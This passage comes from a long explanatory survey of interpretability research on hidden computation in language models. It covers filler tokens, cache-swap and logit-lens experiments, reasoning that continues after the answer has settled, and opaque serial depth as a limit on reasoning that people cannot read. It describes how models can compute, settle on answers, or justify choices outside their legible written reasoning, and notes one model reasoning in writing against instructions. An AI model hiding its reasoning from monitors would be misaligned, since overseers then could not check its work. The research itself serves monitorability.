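The prompt announced the filler as extra space to process the problem, and a reader suggested that this announcement might simply make the model treat the task more seriously. Greenblatt tested this by announcing the filler and then leaving it out. Opus 4.5 scored 45.8% this way and 50.4% with the filler but no announcement, so the tokens themselves matter. Dots and placeholder Latin worked about as well as counting, so the content of the tokens mattered little in this case.

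Stating the problem five times worked as well as filler for Opus 4.5, and better for some weaker models. Qwen3 235B, which gained little from counting, went from 31.6% to 35.8% with repeats. Unlike filler, though, a repeat contains the problem itself. Attention only covers earlier text, so the model processes the first words of a problem without access to the rest until it reaches a second copy. Repeats also raised Gemini 3 Pro's arithmetic score to 68.3%, so its collapse with counting seems to come from that filler rather than an inability to use extra positions.

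Both sets of problems involve a lot of arithmetic, and Greenblatt warns that filler might help with nothing else.

### What the model stores at the dots

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) examines the internals of two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, as they process filler. It uses four kinds of question, each with a hidden intermediate value that the researchers knew.

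| Question | DeepSeek V3, without → with filler | Kimi K2, without → with filler |
|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number ("the age at which Mozart died plus 93") | 54% → 72% | – |
| Two facts added together (the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon) | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| A letter of an unnamed word (the last letter of the capital of Haryana) | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| System of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

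In one of the systems of equations, a variable is 50, another is twice that minus 21, and the question asks for twice the second variable minus 29. The model has to get from 50 to 100, 79, 158 and finally 129. (Kimi K2 had a slightly easier version.)

The longest chain of steps produced the largest gain, which is possible even if filler adds only width. Four steps can fit into DeepSeek V3's roughly 60 layers, and part of the task is parallel, since the model also has to pick the relevant definitions out of five. On two-fact questions the overall gain was small, but counting filler turned about 9% of the answers from wrong to right, so it must also have turned many right answers wrong.

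Without dots, the answer position in DeepSeek V3 gave up to 15.8% of its attention to the question, at layer 40. With dots, this fell to 3% or 4%, and the dots received 13% to 18%. The dots in turn attended to the question and to earlier dots, so the model seems to pass information from the question to the dots and from there to the answer.

Logit lens readings show what that information is. In two-fact questions, one atomic number appeared mainly at the first few dots and the other at later ones, and their sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both numbers usually still appeared but their sum did not, so in those cases the model had found the facts but failed to add them.

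In the equations, the intermediate values appeared in the same order through the model's layers as they did without filler, but were spread across many token positions. With written reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. The dots therefore seem to spread out the model's ordinary single-pass calculation rather than act as a silent version of step-by-step writing.

### Swapping the dots' contents

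Attention and lens readings can't show that the answer depends on what the dots contain. To test this, Brauer and colleagues ran two questions with the same added number but different facts, then replaced the cached keys and values at the dots in one run with those from the other. The question's wording and the number and positions of the dots stayed the same.

Across 500 such pairs with 100 dots, the other question's answer rose from about 96th place to 11th in the model's ranking of next tokens. It reached first place in 13% of all cases, and in 22% of those where the model had originally answered the other question correctly and this one wrongly. In the equations, the swap moved the other answer from 236th place to 15th. It changed what the model wrote 35% of the time, usually to some third answer, and the model wrote the other question's answer in only 6% of cases.

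A full swap is hard to achieve because the answer position can still read the original question directly. The large, specific changes in rank show that the dots hold information about the particular problem and that the model uses it. The low rate of full swaps suggests that much of the answer also comes from elsewhere.

It also matters where the information is. With 50 dots, which formatting extends to 53 filler positions, the lens could read the first atomic number at 12 positions. Swapping only those 12 produced 93% of the effect of swapping all 53. Swapping the other 41 had little effect and never changed the model's answer to the answer to the other question.

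### Reading the hidden values

To test whether someone could recover these values without knowing what to look for, Brauer and colleagues applied the logit lens to the second half of the layers at every dot. They subtracted each token's average probability across all the questions from its probability on the given question, which removes tokens that are always present, then summed the differences over layers and dots. They gave the 50 highest-scoring tokens to another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and asked it what the first model had been thinking about.

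The correct values were among Sonnet's top two guesses in 82% to 94% of cases, depending on the model and the task. Without Sonnet's help, they were among the top two tokens of the relevant kind in 35% to 85% of cases.

Sonnet used the token list to infer the values, rather than relying only on the kind of task. On DeepSeek V3's two-fact questions, Sonnet's success rate fell from 82% to 39% when the researchers replaced the two correct numbers in the list with random ones. It fell to 36% when they instead kept only the numbers, because names of chemical elements had helped Sonnet choose the right pair. Sonnet almost never succeeded when given the token list from a different question.

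These rates come from questions the model answered correctly, and it would have answered many of them correctly without the dots, so the rates don't measure how much the hidden work helped. No one had trained these models to hide their work, and the prompt told Sonnet to look for "two numbers" or a specific thing such as a person or place. A number or a city is easy to express as a token, and Brauer and colleagues acknowledge that a goal or an intention to deceive would be harder to find.

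### Gains that depend on the filler

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models with 17 kinds of filler on arithmetic, four-digit multiplication and counting variables in code. They report gains of up to 13 percentage points. The table shows some of the results for counting from 1 to 100, with ten solved examples in the prompt.

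| Model | Arithmetic, without → with filler | Multiplication, without → with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% → 40.2% | 61.0% → 65.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | 70.6% → 77.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% → 14.1% | 77.0% → 82.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% → 9.7% | 69.6% → 69.2% |
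| GLM-5 | 11.9% → 13.4% | 42.2% → 39.2% |

Claude Opus 4.6 appeared to gain 30 points on arithmetic with filler, but that figure is unreliable. The model reasoned in writing in about 90% of its outputs, despite being told not to. The researchers discarded those outputs, and the remaining problems were probably easier than average. They could prevent Opus 4.5 from reasoning in writing, which lowered its score with filler from 67% to about 57%.

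The effect of filler can depend on which tokens are used as well as how many. Opus 4.5 gained from almost every kind, which is roughly what we would expect if only the number of extra tokens mattered. But Qwen3-235B's results depended on the filler and the rest of the prompt together. On multiplication, random numbers and the digits of pi lowered its accuracy when the prompt contained no solved examples, but they were among the most helpful fillers when it contained ten. Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy fell from 90.6% to almost zero after lists of animals or fruits, because it wrote long outputs instead of short answers. Since that drop came from the format of the replies, it is weak evidence of how much the model can compute.

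The team also compared where two fillers take effect in Qwen3-235B, which has 94 layers. When the model counted variables in code, animal names helped a lot and Fibonacci numbers only a little. They ran the model with Fibonacci numbers but, at a single layer, replaced the states at all the filler positions with those from a run with animal names. Doing this at any layer up to 30 recovered more than 90% of the difference between the two fillers. That is unsurprising for the earliest layers, where swapping the states is nearly the same as swapping the words.

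After that, the swap recovered less of the difference: 54% at layer 50, 40% at layer 60, and nothing from layer 70 up. By then, the information the answer position used from the animal names had apparently already reached it. The last quarter of the layers at the filler positions contributed nothing to the advantage, which agrees with the evidence from ordinary text that the top layers do little for later words. However, this is one comparison on one task.

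In another experiment, filler helped Opus 4.5 meet a simple extra condition in its instructions without making its main answers less accurate. The gains on harder conditions were not significant.

### Training on filler

Attempts to train models directly to compute with filler tokens have mostly failed. Baherwani and colleagues used reinforcement learning on Qwen3-235B and let it choose its own filler. On multiplication, it soon settled on colours, fruits and the words of the NATO alphabet. It got better at the task, but the filler gave no lasting advantage after training. Fine-tuning on examples didn't produce a lasting advantage either. Brauer and colleagues note that Goyal and colleagues had earlier got mixed results when they introduced pause tokens only in fine-tuning.

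*The Temporal Residual* suggests a possible reason. It compares a standard model with a version that has feedback, which passes results from deeper layers to the next position. The researchers trained both on reasoning texts in which filler replaced 25% to 90% of the tokens. With 1,024 filler tokens before the answer, the standard model did 1.7 percentage points worse than when it answered immediately, and the version with feedback 10.3 points better. The gain disappeared when the researchers blocked the feedback at the filler positions.

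With feedback, each filler token can build on the deepest results of the one before, so the chain of steps gets longer. The comparison is based on one training run of each kind. If the result holds up, the standard model lacked depth for those problems, and extra width was of little use.

It is still unclear why large models such as Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3 benefit from meaningless extra tokens without being taught to use them. One possible explanation is the circuit sharing that Rofin and colleagues proposed. If so, the computation a model has learned to do just before answering a question may also run, in part, at each dot after the question.

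### Could the gain come from something else?

Adding dots also has effects unrelated to any computation at the dots. It moves the answer further from the question, and the dots take up some of the attention that would have gone to other tokens.

Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, found that placing a long row of slashes before the question improved the results of six models. A model processes those slashes without access to the question, so it can't work on the question there. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 72.3% to 74.6% on a set of 500 maths problems. Qwen2.5-32B rose from 17.6% to 22.8% on a harder set of only 30 problems, a gain of about one and a half correct answers per run.

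Their explanation starts from the fact that attention weights sum to one. If the slashes together take 20% of the attention at some position, the weights on all the other tokens shrink to 80% of what they were. The slashes are identical, so they contribute nearly the same vector every time:

new attention output = λ × old attention output + constant shift

Here λ is the share of attention left for the other tokens, 0.8 in the example. Shi and colleagues found that this change leaves fewer units of the first feed-forward network close to zero. They got similar improvements by adjusting those units directly, without extra tokens. It is less clear why this should help with reasoning, but they suggest that it strengthens the representation of digits and operators.

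This can't fully explain the larger gains. Brauer and colleagues got no improvement from filler before the question. For Opus 4.5, Baherwani and colleagues found that repeating the word "pause" after a multiplication question added 8.9 points, compared with 1.6 before it. On arithmetic, the same filler added 6.7 points after the question and subtracted 1.6 before it. But only filler after the question puts distance between the question and the answer, so distance could still explain part of the difference.

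The most direct evidence for the rival explanation comes from an experiment on Qwen3-235B. With no solved examples in the prompt, counting filler raised its multiplication accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%. Baherwani and colleagues then blocked the filler positions from attending to anything before them, so that nothing there could depend on the question. Accuracy was 60.7%, so almost all of the gain remained. In this setting, the model can't have gained accuracy by using the filler positions to work on the problem. The gain also remained under the same block when the prompt contained ten solved examples and the filler was random numbers. Accuracy was 64.3% without filler, 66.4% with it, and 68.4% with the filler blocked.

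Qwen3-235B is also one of the models that benefit least from counting, and its gains of two to four points may not have the same cause as DeepSeek V3's 30-point gain on equations. In DeepSeek V3, the cache swaps pushed the model towards another question's answer without changing the number or position of the dots, so a change in distance or a general weakening of attention can't explain the effect. The swaps show that the model uses what it computes at the dots, but not how much of the 30-point gain comes from that computation. Blocking the dots from attending to the equations would measure this. If accuracy fell back to 31%, the gain would depend on information about the problem reaching the dots. If it stayed near 61%, position or attention effects would be the better explanation for DeepSeek V3 too.

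## What if the answer is settled before the written reasoning ends?

A reasoning model can settle its answer partway through its text as well as partway through its layers. It might reach "Canberra" after two sentences and write forty more before giving that answer. To find where the answer settled, researchers have to estimate what the model would answer if it stopped at earlier points in the text, and they can do this in three ways.

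### Reading an unfinished answer

The simplest way to find when the answer is settled is to force the model to answer early. Researchers cut the reasoning after some sentence, add the marker that ends it and a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and record what the model writes. Doing this after every sentence shows the point from which the forced answer always matches the final one. But the model runs new forward passes to write the forced answer and may work it out in those, so a match shows only that the text so far was enough for the model to reach the answer.

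Probes avoid this problem because they use only states the model has already computed. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that probes on a single token's state barely beat chance, but a probe that takes a weighted average over all the tokens so far worked better.

The third way is to compare the probabilities of a fixed set of answers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, used yes-or-no questions, for which one number is enough:

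δ = log P(continuing with "yes") − log P(continuing with "no")

Suppose a model is halfway through its reasoning and gives a 2% probability to writing "Verdict: yes" next and 0.2% to "Verdict: no". Neither is likely yet, but "yes" is ten times as likely as "no", so δ, the natural log of that ratio, is 2.3. Zhang and colleagues count the answer as settled from the first token where δ is at least 2 in the direction of the eventual answer and never changes sign afterwards.

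In one experiment, Qwen3-4B had to decide whether four numbers add up to an even number. The model filled in a template with two subtotals, the total, the word "even" or "odd", and the verdict. Its answer settled an average of 17 tokens before it appeared, in a response of about 43 tokens. On a task comparing two sums, this lead was 31 tokens. In a replication with stricter formatting, the leads fell to between 3.5 and 13.7 tokens. In the original template, the word "even" comes roughly 3.5 tokens before the verdict, so the shortest leads may only mean that the model had just written "even" or "odd".

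The model also settled on wrong answers, in eight of the 64 comparison problems. As with layers, this definition can only be applied in hindsight. On the even-or-odd problems, stopping once δ passed 2 and kept its sign for three tokens gave the eventual answer only about 52% of the time, which is close to chance.

### Easy and hard questions

Boppana and colleagues compared their probe and forced answers with the judgments of another language model, which read the reasoning up to some point and had to name the answer the reasoning had reached, if any. On MMLU exam questions, which mostly test recall, the probe could predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B with high accuracy from the start, long before the model reading the text could. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all the methods started near chance and improved more gradually.

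The team measured how much the probe's rate of improvement differed from the reader's. A value near zero means the text reveals the answer about as fast as the model reaches it. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so its text lagged behind on the hard GPQA-Diamond questions as well.

In 215 of 522 MMLU responses from DeepSeek-R1, the probe was at least 90% confident at the first step and stayed that confident throughout. In one of these responses, the model wrote that it needed to recall the term "New World Order" and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence didn't change. Boppana and colleagues call this kind of reasoning performative. How common it is depends on what the model already knows. On the same kind of questions, the answers of a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's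 outputs became readable mostly in the second half of the text.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found instead that when the answer is settled depends more on the model than on task difficulty. They made each model answer after every sentence of its reasoning and located the sentence that raised its confidence the most. That sentence came after 13% to 23% of the tokens in Gemma 4 26B and after 43% to 68% in gpt-oss-20b, depending on the task. But they left out every question the model could answer correctly without reasoning. That removes many of the easy questions on which Boppana and colleagues saw the largest gap, so the two findings may not conflict.

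Scalena and colleagues also changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition maths problems.

| Numbers changed | Same answer, changes up to the key sentence | Same answer, changes after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The comparison favours the later text, because the model could still read an intact copy of its earlier reasoning when the later numbers were changed. Even so, changing half of them altered 28% of the answers. The model evidently uses its later text, so the paper's term for it, "epiphenomenal" (a by-product without effect), is too strong.

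### Text that runs past the answer, step by step

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied nine open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on seven sets of maths, logic, planning and knowledge problems. At each step of the reasoning, the researchers used the logit lens to check whether the correct answer had a probability above 0.3, and also checked whether the answer had appeared in the text. The two checks agreed on 61.9% of steps.

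Their detectors flagged 168,302 mismatches, and 58.0% of these were steps where the lens reading hardly changed. They interpret these steps as text written after the model had settled on an answer. In 314 responses they examined more closely, such steps made up 31% of all steps on average, and the answer never changed during them.

This interpretation is less certain than that check suggests. The rule flags any step where the lens and the text disagree and the reading is flat. That would include steps where the text already contains the answer but the lens doesn't show it. About 85% of the flagged steps came from responses in which the lens was never two or more steps ahead of the text. The closer check covered 1,704 steps, less than 2% of the flagged steps.

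The interventions are better evidence. When the team cut the reasoning off at a flagged step, accuracy was 7.8 points higher than when they cut it off at a random step. Replacing the text of flagged steps left accuracy almost unchanged, while replacing other steps lowered it more. So the answer doesn't seem to depend on much of the text of the flagged steps.

They also removed the direction for the answer's token from the state at a single layer. The effect was largest in a 32-billion-parameter model on 20 planning problems, where 55% of the answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse. On the graduate science questions, at most 10% changed this way. These results are weak evidence about when the model settled on its answer, because removing a token's direction also makes the token hard to write. In one case, the model wrote only repeated fragments of the answer.

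Agreement varied more between tasks than between models. On the planning problems it was low in all nine models, at 4% to 37% of steps. Yet models almost never solve these problems without written reasoning, and solve more than 94% with it. An early reading therefore doesn't mean the model could have solved the problem without the text. In a tenth model, though, agreement was highest on these problems, at 93%.

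### Is the probe reading the answer or the next word?

The logit lens reads the next token, so a high reading for "16" may only mean that the model is about to write "16". In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the reading for "16" was zero while the model wrote out the inequality that gives 16, and rose to one when the model wrote that the minimum is 16.

*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) tested whether probes have the same weakness. It trained one probe to predict the candidate the model was about to name and another to predict its final answer, then applied both just before the model named a wrong candidate. On artificial reasoning problems, the probes identified Qwen3.5-4B's next candidate 97% of the time but its final answer only 22% of the time, close to the 19% expected from guessing. The result reversed for Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions, with a probe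 that could use all the text so far. That set-up is much closer to the one in *Reasoning Theater*, so the early readings on MMLU probably do reflect the final answer.

The pattern doesn't extend to every task. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) found that on step-by-step arithmetic, models could sometimes give the right answer immediately but lost it as the reasoning went on. The forced answer became stable only near the end.

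### How often later text corrects a mistake

Models can continue past a settled answer in their written reasoning as well as across their layers. According to *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026), 41% to 52% of the reasoning tokens in five models came after the point where the model, if made to stop and answer, would first have given its final answer. Some of those answers may have changed and then changed back, so the share of tokens written after the answer settled is probably lower.

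Most of the text after a model's first answer repeats an answer it has already given. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,427 responses from each of eight reasoning models on maths problems and marked each possible answer the models wrote down. More than 90% of the later answers matched the one before, and usually fewer than 2% replaced a wrong answer with a right one. The text after the first answer took up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

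*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found even fewer corrections. When DeepSeek-R1 checked its work after reaching an answer, it fixed five wrong answers, all of them formatting errors. Another model, QwQ, fixed none and changed three right answers to wrong ones. Models can also settle early on a wrong answer. In *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026), a model answering questions about images had settled on the wrong option by the midpoint of its reasoning in 34% of its errors.

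More text helps when the model has not yet reached an answer. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) forced a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model to answer every 512 tokens. Among responses still running between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, continuing raised accuracy by 8.5 points. Yet on the usual graph of accuracy against length, accuracy fell by 8.3 points over the same range. The model finishes easy problems sooner, so hard problems make up a growing share of the remaining responses, and this alone lowered the average by 16.8 points. A falling graph therefore doesn't show that longer reasoning makes answers worse.

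Real losses of a right answer occur but are rare. Zhou and colleagues took 379 places in the reasoning where the model had a right answer and let it continue four times from each. The model kept the answer all four times at 348 of these places, and accuracy fell by an average of 3.6 percentage points.

### What stopping early saves

| Study and task | Tokens saved | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Boppana and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU | 68% | 97% of the original |
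| Boppana and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 on GPQA-Diamond | 50% | 97% of the original |
| Scalena and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b on maths | 26% | 98% of the original |
| Scalena and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b on logic puzzles | 6% | 97% → 86% |
| Kang and colleagues, five sets of maths problems | 24.5% | falls by up to 2.9% |

The results are uneven. On the logic puzzles, stopping early lowered accuracy by 11 points and saved almost no tokens. Better stopping rules could save more tokens, but Zhou and colleagues' results suggest they wouldn't raise accuracy much. With their 1.5-billion-parameter model, even an oracle rule that used the right answers to decide when to stop raised accuracy by only 1.8 points, while saving 39% of the tokens. None of the 44 practical rules they tried on that model improved accuracy while using fewer tokens.

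Stopping the reasoning early can also have side effects that accuracy scores don't measure. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that models sometimes continue reasoning in the reply after a forced stop, so stopping saves less computation. Some correct answers also came with weaker supporting reasoning.

### What the later text is for

Some of the reasoning written after the answer is settled is checking, and it can correct errors. Zhou and colleagues inserted a false correction ("Wait, I made an error earlier", followed by a wrong answer) into reasoning that had already reached the right answer. The model was right 32% of the time when forced to answer immediately afterwards, but 94% of the time when it continued writing, almost as often as without the insertion. Boppana and colleagues also found that reconsiderations and changes of direction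 were about twice as frequent in responses where the probe was less confident, so at least some of them reflect real uncertainty.

Later text may also help a reader follow the argument, which would fit the weaker justifications that models give when their reasoning is stopped early. But training mostly rewards reasoning models for correct final answers. Boppana and colleagues point out that this encourages a model to stay on topic but not to be brief or reveal its answer early. Much of the extra text could therefore be habit. Kang and colleagues found that models recheck more on easier problems, where they need it least.

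The same text can still be useful for training. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on sets of responses cut off at different points, from the first written answer to the sixth, with the same total number of tokens in each set. Training on the longest versions raised accuracy by 4.05 points compared with training on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and later corrections for only 0.3.

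A model's written reasoning can also justify a choice it has already made. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could sometimes tell from a model's internal state, before it had written any reasoning, whether it would call an outside tool such as a search engine. When they pushed the state towards the other choice, the model changed its behaviour in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and test, and then often wrote reasoning that justified the new choice.

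The model might also use the reasoning it writes after settling on an answer for computation that the words don't describe, as it can with filler tokens. Scalena and colleagues leave open whether this extra reasoning adjusts the model's confidence or helps with follow-up questions. Testing only the final answer would not reveal either effect.

### Surplus text and surplus layers

The weights fix what the remaining layers will do, but the rest of a written text can vary because the software usually samples each token. Two continuations of the same text can end in different answers, so an answer is settled only with some probability, which researchers can estimate by sampling several continuations.

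The two kinds of surplus also allow different amounts of sequential work. In the "Canberra" example, only 30 layers remain, whereas two hundred surplus tokens bring two hundred new passes through all 80 layers. That is enough for a long calculation in which each step uses the result of the one before. But any chain of steps too long for one pass has to go through written tokens, and someone can read those tokens even if they don't describe the calculation.

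## How much reasoning can a model do before it must write something down?

To test how many reasoning steps current models can complete in one forward pass, researchers can ask them questions that need several facts in sequence and allow no written reasoning. They can also count how many operations in a row the architecture permits, which gives a limit that training cannot raise.

### Two or three facts in a row

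To complete "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is", a model has to identify John Lennon and then recall Yoko Ono. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran et al., 2024) traced prompts of this kind through older Llama and Pythia models. The intermediate answer, here John Lennon, appeared in the early layers, at the words that describe him. The second step came only afterward, in later layers, at the end of the prompt.

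The second step can therefore start too late, after the layers that could look up Lennon's wife have run. To test this, the team copied the state from a later layer into an earlier one and let the model continue from there, so that the late result went through the same layers again. For up to 66% of the questions that a model had answered wrongly, at least one such move produced the right answer. This shows that the models often had the knowledge they needed. The team tried many pairs of layers, though, so using one fixed pair might correct fewer of the errors.

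Newer models are better at reasoning without writing down intermediate steps. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning...*, Greenblatt (2026) had models immediately answer questions such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. (Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon.)

| Model | Two facts | Three facts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
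| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |

Every model scored at or near chance on the four-fact questions. If each extra fact had reduced Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy by the same proportion, it would still have answered about 19% of them correctly. The steeper drop could mean that the model runs out of layers, but the longer questions may also have been harder in other ways.

Scores like these depend on what a model has learned as well as on its depth. A model may also leave much of its depth unused, since models didn't use more layers for harder problems in Csordás and colleagues' tests. A firm upper limit on how much a model can reason before writing something down therefore has to come from its architecture.

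### Counting the longest chain

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a limit on how much reasoning a model can do before it must write something down. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of dependent operations that doesn't pass through readable text. Designers disagree about what a layer is, and an attention step involves more operations in a row than a single matrix multiplication, so the measure counts operations even though counting layers would be simpler.

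The three Google DeepMind researchers instead break a network down into elementary operations. Each operation either combines two numbers, for instance by adding or multiplying them, or transforms a single number. Operations that don't depend on each other's results can run at the same time. The depth is the number of operations on the longest path from input to output.

One small example is a network with one input, two layers of four units each, and one output. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the products. The units in the two layers then replace any negative result with zero.

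| Part of the network | Multiplying | Adding | Replacing negatives | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 1 | – | 1 | 2 |
| Second layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | – | 3 |

Adding four numbers takes two steps, because the network can add two pairs at the same time and then add the two sums. Adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up. The network performs 47 operations, but its total depth is only 9. With eight units per layer, it would perform 159 operations, but the depth would rise only to 11.

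Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure a language model's opaque serial depth between points that people can read. They treat written tokens as readable, so each token ends one chain of computation and begins another. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning therefore has the same opaque serial depth as one forward pass over a text of that length.

For Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, they calculated limits of 4,490 operations for the smallest version and 11,662 for the largest. The largest has 62 layers, so each layer contributes about 188 operations. The length of the text hardly matters:

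depth ≤ 11,322 + 20 × log₂(number of tokens)

Doubling the text adds only 20 operations.

These numbers are upper limits because a cleverer arrangement of the same calculation might need fewer steps, and nobody has a practical way to find the shortest. (The definition excludes arrangements of enormous size. Otherwise one could replace any network with a giant table that lists the right output for every possible input.)

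One step of reasoning can take many of the sequential operations counted in a model's depth. Adding up 8,192 products in pairs takes 13 operations in a row, and that sum may be a small part of recalling one fact. A model can therefore have a depth of many thousands and still fail to chain four facts together.

The measure is more useful for comparing designs. In one proposed design, the model feeds its final state back into the first layer instead of writing a token, so the chain continues from one pass to the next. If Gemma 3 27B took 100 such steps, its limit would rise from 11,662 to more than a million. If a model had a permanent memory for storing vectors that humans can't read, and could build on them later, its depth would have no fixed limit.

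The evidence is mixed on whether mixture-of-experts models, which have many feed-forward networks in each layer and use only a few per token, are shallower than ordinary ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest they are. Their software gave a depth of 4,096 for a test model of this kind and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, but the test model had 28 layers and Gemma 3 12B has 48, which explains part of the gap. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) used the same software in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* and got 21,235 for the mixture-of-experts version of Gemma 4 and 13,750 for a slightly larger ordinary version.

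### Which text counts as readable?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues let the user decide which points in a computation people can read. They suggest asking whether someone could answer questions about the model's reasoning from the output at a given point, or whether training pushed that output towards human language. This decision can change the result enormously.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, replace most of this judgment with a rule that someone can apply before training begins. Most of them work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and Greenblatt is one of the co-authors. Under their rule, a point counts as readable only if it meets three conditions:

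- Pretraining taught the model to produce something people understand there, such as ordinary text or code.
- The possible outputs are still the ones from pretraining. Adding new tokens without a human meaning breaks this condition, and so does passing on a vector or a blend of several tokens.
- Nobody has changed the model so that it treats the tokens as a code for some other kind of data, such as its own internal states.

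The rule sets strict requirements for a model's design but loose ones for the text it writes. If reinforcement learning gradually turned a model's reasoning into gibberish, the text would still count as readable, so a low depth doesn't guarantee that anyone can follow the tokens. Sheffield and colleagues accept this because nobody can know before training how legible the reasoning will be.

They also count operations differently, allowing any function of two 32-bit numbers as a single operation. For a standard transformer, this gives roughly

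depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

where L is the number of layers, d the number of values in the state and S the number of tokens in the text, with both logarithms rounded up. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers and 8,192 values. For a text of 131,072 tokens, its depth is

80 × (4 × 13 + 17 + 17) = 6,880

Doubling the number of values would add 320 operations, and doubling the number of layers would add 6,880. Models can therefore get much larger without getting much deeper.

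The depth of open models has grown slowly in recent years, and none that reasons in ordinary text has a depth above 17,000. Sheffield and colleagues would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. Developers have mostly lengthened the total chain of reasoning by having models write more.

Two recent models have unusually high depth for their number of layers. Kimi K3's extra depth comes from layers that keep a fixed-size summary of earlier text, because updating the summary takes more sequential steps than ordinary attention. Sheffield and colleagues find this somewhat concerning. They consider DeepSeek-V4-Pro's extra depth an artifact of their definition, because it comes from a procedure with many sequential steps but very little computation.

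Different ways of counting give very different totals. By the newer method, the layers of Gemma 3 1B come to 1,922 operations, less than half of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' limit for the whole model. Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, once suggested that a model no longer relies mainly on text if it can do more than 100,000 operations in a row without text. According to the post *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* (2026), Roger counted about 400 operations for one pass through GPT-3, so the threshold would allow 250 passes. The formula above gives about 8,000 operations for GPT-3, which would allow only 12 passes. Sheffield and colleagues recommend that developers of secret models report depth as a multiple of a publicly known model's depth, using the same method to count both.

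### DiffusionGemma

DiffusionGemma, an open model from Google DeepMind, starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times, instead of writing one token after another. It is either very deep or about as deep as an ordinary model, depending on what counts as readable.

Between revisions, the model passes on the current tokens and one extra vector per position. The vector is a weighted average of token embeddings. If a position currently has a 60% probability of "Canberra", 30% of "Sydney" and 10% of "Melbourne", the vector is

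0.6 × Canberra + 0.3 × Sydney + 0.1 × Melbourne

The visible token shows only one city, but the next revision can use all three. Engels and colleagues calculated the depth with and without counting these intermediate states as readable.

| Model | Intermediate states | Upper limit on depth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B, the ordinary counterpart | – | 21,235 |
| DiffusionGemma | unreadable | 608,016 |
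| DiffusionGemma | readable | 23,571 |

So DiffusionGemma is either 28.6 times or 1.1 times as deep as the ordinary model. (In practice it usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions, which would cut the larger figure to about a third.)

To find out which figure is more realistic, the team limited the information the vectors could carry. They kept only the probabilities of the eight most likely tokens at each position, or only those above 3%, and made the rest uniform. The model did as well as before on tests of coding, maths and science, so its performance on them evidently doesn't depend on information in the probabilities of unlikely tokens.

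The researchers then examined the remaining tokens on 800 prompts from real users. Most of the more probable ones were the word that ended up at that position, a word that ended up nearby, or something similar in meaning, so the vectors seem to carry mainly guesses about the final text. When the researchers always kept eight tokens, many were hard to interpret, because the model was often nearly certain of the first and the other seven were more or less arbitrary.

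Someone who can read every snapshot may still not know how the model got from one to the next. The model can change any position at every revision, and later words can influence earlier ones, so the order of the text may not match the order of the reasoning.

Under Sheffield and colleagues' rule, DiffusionGemma still counts as very deep because its vectors are blends that have no counterpart in ordinary text. They see value in attempts to interpret such vectors but expect these methods to work less well on larger models. Engels and colleagues also caution that their result relies on details of this model's design and training, and that a lot of reinforcement learning aimed only at correct results might make the vectors much harder to read. The two groups largely agree about DiffusionGemma as it is now, but differ on whether a depth figure should describe the current model or what further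 training could make of the same design.

### Running the same layers again

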